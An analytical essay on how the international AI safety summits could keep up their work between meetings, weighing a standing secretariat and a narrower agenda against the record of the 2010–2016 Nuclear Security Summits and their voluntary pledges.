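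The argument dates from just before the Paris summit, when nobody yet knew how many companies would meet the deadline there. Several published safety frameworks within days of the summit, which supports the argument. But the governments' risk thresholds, due at the same summit, never appeared. Deadlines seem to work best when one party can finish the job alone, such as a company writing its own policy, and much less well for a large group with nobody in charge.

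Some of the projects also have their own staff, who continue working when a host loses interest. Straight after the Bletchley Park summit, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the new scientific panel could be the first step towards a permanent organisation for assessing advanced models. On this view, a project passed from host to host can grow into a permanent body instead of having to replace one. Three years later, Bengio's Report has continued under two hosts with other priorities but still doesn't belong to a permanent organisation.

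Voluntary projects can attract governments that would refuse a treaty. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, explain that the Obama administration used voluntary pledges because Washington was sceptical of treaties and officials needed another way to address problems that no country could solve alone. The Trump administration may be similar in this respect. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes a global AI treaty as "a distant dream", so the realistic alternative to voluntary projects may be no cooperation at all. Yet even a project without obligations can lose a member, as happened when the United States declined to put its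 name to Bengio's Report in the same month that it endorsed the declaration.

Governments could also start work without first negotiating a founding agreement. Velasco and colleagues think this kept initial costs low, but they warn that negotiations may be more complex if governments later want a secretariat. Such negotiations would probably be harder now than when they wrote, because the New Delhi Declaration has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration had signatories, and all of them might want a say in who runs and funds a secretariat.

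### The case against

Velasco and colleagues list tracking commitments among the jobs a secretariat could do between summits. Without tracking, a government that keeps an expensive promise looks no better than one that has forgotten a similar promise, so governments have less reason to keep the next one.

The Oxford researchers also worried about the series' dependence on its hosts. A host has to organise a complex event quickly and persuade others to make commitments. The first hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety, but later ones might not. The projects that continue between summits depend on even fewer governments. Britain provides most of the Report's secretariat and coordinates the network of testing institutes, so one round of British budget cuts could damage both.

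A host can also ignore the work it inherits. The January 2025 memo warned that important initiatives could be neglected if each host set its own agenda. Within weeks, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account for RUSI, the Paris organisers had put the discussion of Bengio's Report in a back room. Permanent staff could have asked for a better slot, but even under the memo's proposals the host would have had the final say.

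Chatham House objects more broadly that, although each summit has made progress, limited and non-binding efforts look less significant as the technology accelerates and international tensions grow. A secretariat would not solve this. Its staff could record that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and could ask why, but they could not make the company pause. Only law could do that, and governments do not need a summit secretariat to pass laws.

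### What the Oxford researchers proposed

The January 2025 memo has about 30 authors, including Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees and the former British official Henry de Zoete. They held a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. This gave them unusual inside knowledge, but several had worked on the summits or their products and so had a stake in the series.

They recommended a small core team rather than a large institution. The team would stay for several summits and work alongside each host's own staff. It would supply the memory and follow-up that the existing projects lack, and the host could still shape the event. A fully independent secretariat would provide more continuity, but governments would have to agree on where to put it. The OECD is an obvious candidate, but China is not a member and might not trust it.

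Velasco and colleagues thought that political will mattered more than any particular design. If governments care enough about a project, it may survive without a secretariat, and if they don't, they are unlikely to pay for one. A small team would be most useful when governments are willing to keep a promise but are busy with other things.

The memo included a timetable, which makes it possible to compare its proposals with what happened.

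| Proposed step | Proposed timing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the next three hosts | Within 6 months | Hosts known through 2028 |
| Begin setting up a secretariat | Within 6 months | Still an ad hoc arrangement |
| Agree formal rules on participation | 6 to 12 months | Each host still decides whom to invite |
| Have three successive hosts plan together | 6 to 12 months | Informal cooperation between hosts |
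| Write standard handover procedures | 6 to 12 months | None published |

Governments have made the most progress on naming hosts, which is also the easiest step because countries want the prestige. They still choose hosts informally. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials said the United Arab Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting later summits. The Oxford researchers had wanted countries to bid and a core group to choose among them.

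In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argued that the series' continued reliance on informal structures and an "ad hoc secretariat" limited its long-term effect on policy. They again recommended a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings to complement the summits. They also raised a newer concern that growing public participation could displace sustained work on frontier AI. India had opened its summit to 300,000 people, according to Brookings. An event of that size can do a lot for public interest in AI, but it leaves organisers less time to follow up on earlier commitments.

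### Would a narrower agenda help?

In her analysis for GovAI before the Paris summit, Velasco argued that the widening agenda was making it harder for hosts to build on each other's work. Promises on many subjects accumulate until it is difficult to remember what participants have agreed. A host with a small staff can't follow up on all of them. Senior officials and executives also can't deal seriously with several subjects at one summit, so they give each a little attention or neglect some.

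She wanted the series to concentrate on advanced AI and work closely with the safety institutes. Organisers would agree on a multi-year framework of goals and change it little in most years. Joint working groups would continue from one summit to the next, although organisers could merge or close them. France and India each set up their own groups instead.

The narrower agenda GovAI proposes would reduce the work a host inherits without requiring a new institution. But hosts widened the agenda to suit their own priorities, and a host that had to spend most of its summit on the concerns raised at Bletchley Park might decide not to host. The proposal therefore depends on the same political will as a secretariat does.

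The Oxford memo proposes dividing each summit into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI. Governments with significant AI capabilities would set its agenda, and leading AI companies could take part. The second would cover the use of AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda and could invite many more countries. This would let a host pursue its own interests without dropping the earlier work.

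The researchers gave a provisional list of 16 members for the first track, and only members of that track could bid to host. Switzerland, which offered to host in 2027 and acknowledged all four earlier summits, is not on the list, so it would have been ineligible under these rules unless the members added it. The case is small, but it illustrates a drawback of formal rules, since the same memo recommends neutral venues and Switzerland is about as neutral a host as the series could find.

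### The Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders had already tried a series of summits based on voluntary promises. In April 2009 President Barack Obama announced a summit on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and misuse. The main concern was that terrorists could obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium and build a bomb. Participants at the first summit endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

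| Summit | Date | Countries | Joint pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | None |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | 21 |

The figures come from Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Russia was the only regular participant to stay away in 2016.

#### House gifts and gift baskets

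At each summit, leaders agreed a joint communiqué by consensus, which left it full of caveats. The more useful promises were "house gifts", in which individual countries pledged to take specific steps themselves. Ukraine, for instance, pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. It sent away more than 100 kilograms that year and finished on time, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The United States provided money and technical assistance, which it expected to cost over $60 million.

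From 2012, groups of countries also offered joint pledges, or "gift baskets". Any participant could propose one, and it needed support from only some of the other countries, so no single country could block it. Some had three signatories, while one in 2016 had 40. The pledges covered subjects such as smuggling, training and the protection of sensitive information.

Gift baskets also carried work from one summit to the next. At The Hague, more than half of the 14 baskets updated pledges from Seoul, and the signatories often reported what they had done since. Cann and colleagues mention one led by a country that had not signed the earlier version. India, by comparison, carried nothing over from earlier AI summits into the New Delhi Declaration.

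Much of this depended on the "sherpas", senior officials who prepared the summits for their leaders. At planning meetings, countries could present a draft gift basket, hear comments and find more supporters. Before the Seoul summit, countries rejected a standard template for reporting progress, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. But more than 90% of participants submitted progress reports in both 2012 and 2014, in whatever form they chose.

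The prospect of another summit with 50 leaders in the room produced more reporting than a legal duty and a permanent agency had. The existing convention on protecting nuclear material requires governments to inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the laws they have passed to carry it out. Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador, writes in a chapter of *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that only a small portion of them did so, and that the IAEA was reluctant to say how many.

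#### How many pledges countries kept

Two non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, counted how many of their 2010 pledges countries had completed. The share was about 60% after one year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped to fund the count. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) put it at about 80% shortly before the Seoul summit.

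In their later report, Cann and colleagues say that countries had met more than 90% by the time of the Seoul summit. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because they count 60 pledges from 2010, while the Arms Control Association, which gives the 80% figure, counts 67. Both 90% of 60 and 80% of 67 are about 54 pledges.

The counters could do this because the White House had published a list of specific promises. They did not try to assess the communiqué or the accompanying work plan because both were vague, with phrases such as "as appropriate". The AI institutes' mission statement is also vague.

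A high completion rate doesn't prove that the summits caused countries to act, because countries chose their own pledges and could include things they had recently done. Cann and colleagues counted Chile's removal of 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was complete before the first summit opened. They also credited Britain with ratifying a treaty against nuclear terrorism, which it had done seven months before that summit. The same problem applies to the AI companies' safety frameworks.

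Physical results are stronger evidence. Between 2010 and the end of 2015, the number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 to 24. Some accounts say it fell from more than 50 to 22, but that larger drop includes decades of earlier work. Countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium. They had long planned some of these removals, but leaders sped them up so they could announce them at a summit.

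#### After the last summit

The Nuclear Security Summits were never meant to be permanent, and leaders were tired of them by 2016. At the last one, they approved action plans for five existing organisations and initiatives: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two international partnerships against nuclear terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Forty countries also agreed to create a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which the sherpas and officials from other countries would keep meeting. It was meant to coordinate work on the summit promises, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*.

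The three host countries had already preserved one gift basket, a pledge by 35 countries at The Hague to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and accept regular reviews by other countries' experts. Later that year, the sponsors had the pledge issued as an official IAEA document, INFCIRC/869, so that any country could join, including those outside the summits. Jordan joined in 2015, and China and India in 2016.

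Shortly before the last nuclear security summit, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that countries could stop making regular pledges once the summits ended, and they largely did. American diplomats spent months trying to persuade countries to bring new pledges to the IAEA's ministers' conference that December. Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, wrote in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that this effort mostly failed and that the conference was less ambitious than the previous one in 2013.

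Almost two years after the last summit, Holgate judged that momentum had slowed and that the hope of strengthening existing organisations had been only partly fulfilled. Working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. Her criticism is more convincing because she had helped to run the summits and had reason to defend their legacy. Her explanations included disputes over the IAEA's budget, resentment among countries that had not been invited, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy.

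The five organisations did continue to work. For example, the IAEA developed ten more online courses, and one of the partnerships held more than ten exercises and workshops. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the action plans, since these organisations had run similar programmes before.

The more durable results no longer needed a leader's attention. Uranium that has left a country is unlikely to return. An amendment extending the convention on nuclear material to domestic storage and use also came into force in 2016, after 26 summit participants had acted on pledges to ratify it. It required governments to hold a review conference five years later, whoever was then in office, which made it more reliable than anything in the gift baskets.

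### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear summits support the claim that deadlines prompt action, at least while another summit is coming and leaders expect questions about their earlier promises. They also support GovAI's argument for a narrow agenda. The organisers deliberately left disarmament and other long-running nuclear disputes to existing forums, which made it easier for officials to return to the same promises every two years. Later summits added some subjects but kept nuclear security at the centre.

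The series also had a more constant sponsor than the AI summits do. The United States started it, hosted it twice and paid for much of the work abroad, all under one president. Holgate worked on it at the White House from beginning to end. In the AI series, Britain has kept some projects going, but it has hosted only one main summit on its own and has since changed governments.

Promises about AI also differ from the nuclear ones. Governments could inspect nuclear sites, pass laws and ship uranium abroad, and outsiders could count many of the results. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and they can publish a safety framework one year and weaken it the next. The technology also changes so fast that a promise may need revision before it is due.

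The most important difference is that the IAEA already existed. It had nuclear experts, security guidance, an assistance fund and teams that could review a country's protection on request. A leader could make a useful pledge by promising to invite one of these teams or follow the agency's guidance, and the agency could help after the summit ended. The ministers who promised AI risk thresholds in Seoul had no comparable agency or established guidance to rely on.

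But the IAEA had not been enough on its own before 2010. The Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon* describes the international approach to nuclear security before the summits as underdeveloped compared with the rules for arms control or nuclear safety. Governments regarded security as a national matter, and the agency could not force them to improve it. The summits brought the leaders' attention that the agency lacked, and relied on the agency for expertise and continuity.

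Governments can combine voluntary pledges with shared reporting rules from the start. Cann and colleagues point to the 2015 climate conference in Paris, where countries made voluntary national pledges, as they had at the nuclear summits. In Paris, however, countries also agreed on a detailed system for monitoring and reporting, and they were to build on their pledges every five years under an existing treaty. Cann and colleagues thought more consistent reporting would have improved the nuclear summits as well. An AI summit series with a small secretariat could adopt similar reporting while letting each country or company choose its own pledges.

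If the AI summits ended, no other body would obviously take over their unfinished work. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could do so, but its current mandate provides for only one more session, according to participants in a Brookings discussion. China is building a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. It may well have the staff and continuity that the summits lack, but the US government is unlikely to trust an organisation based in China with safety tests of American models.
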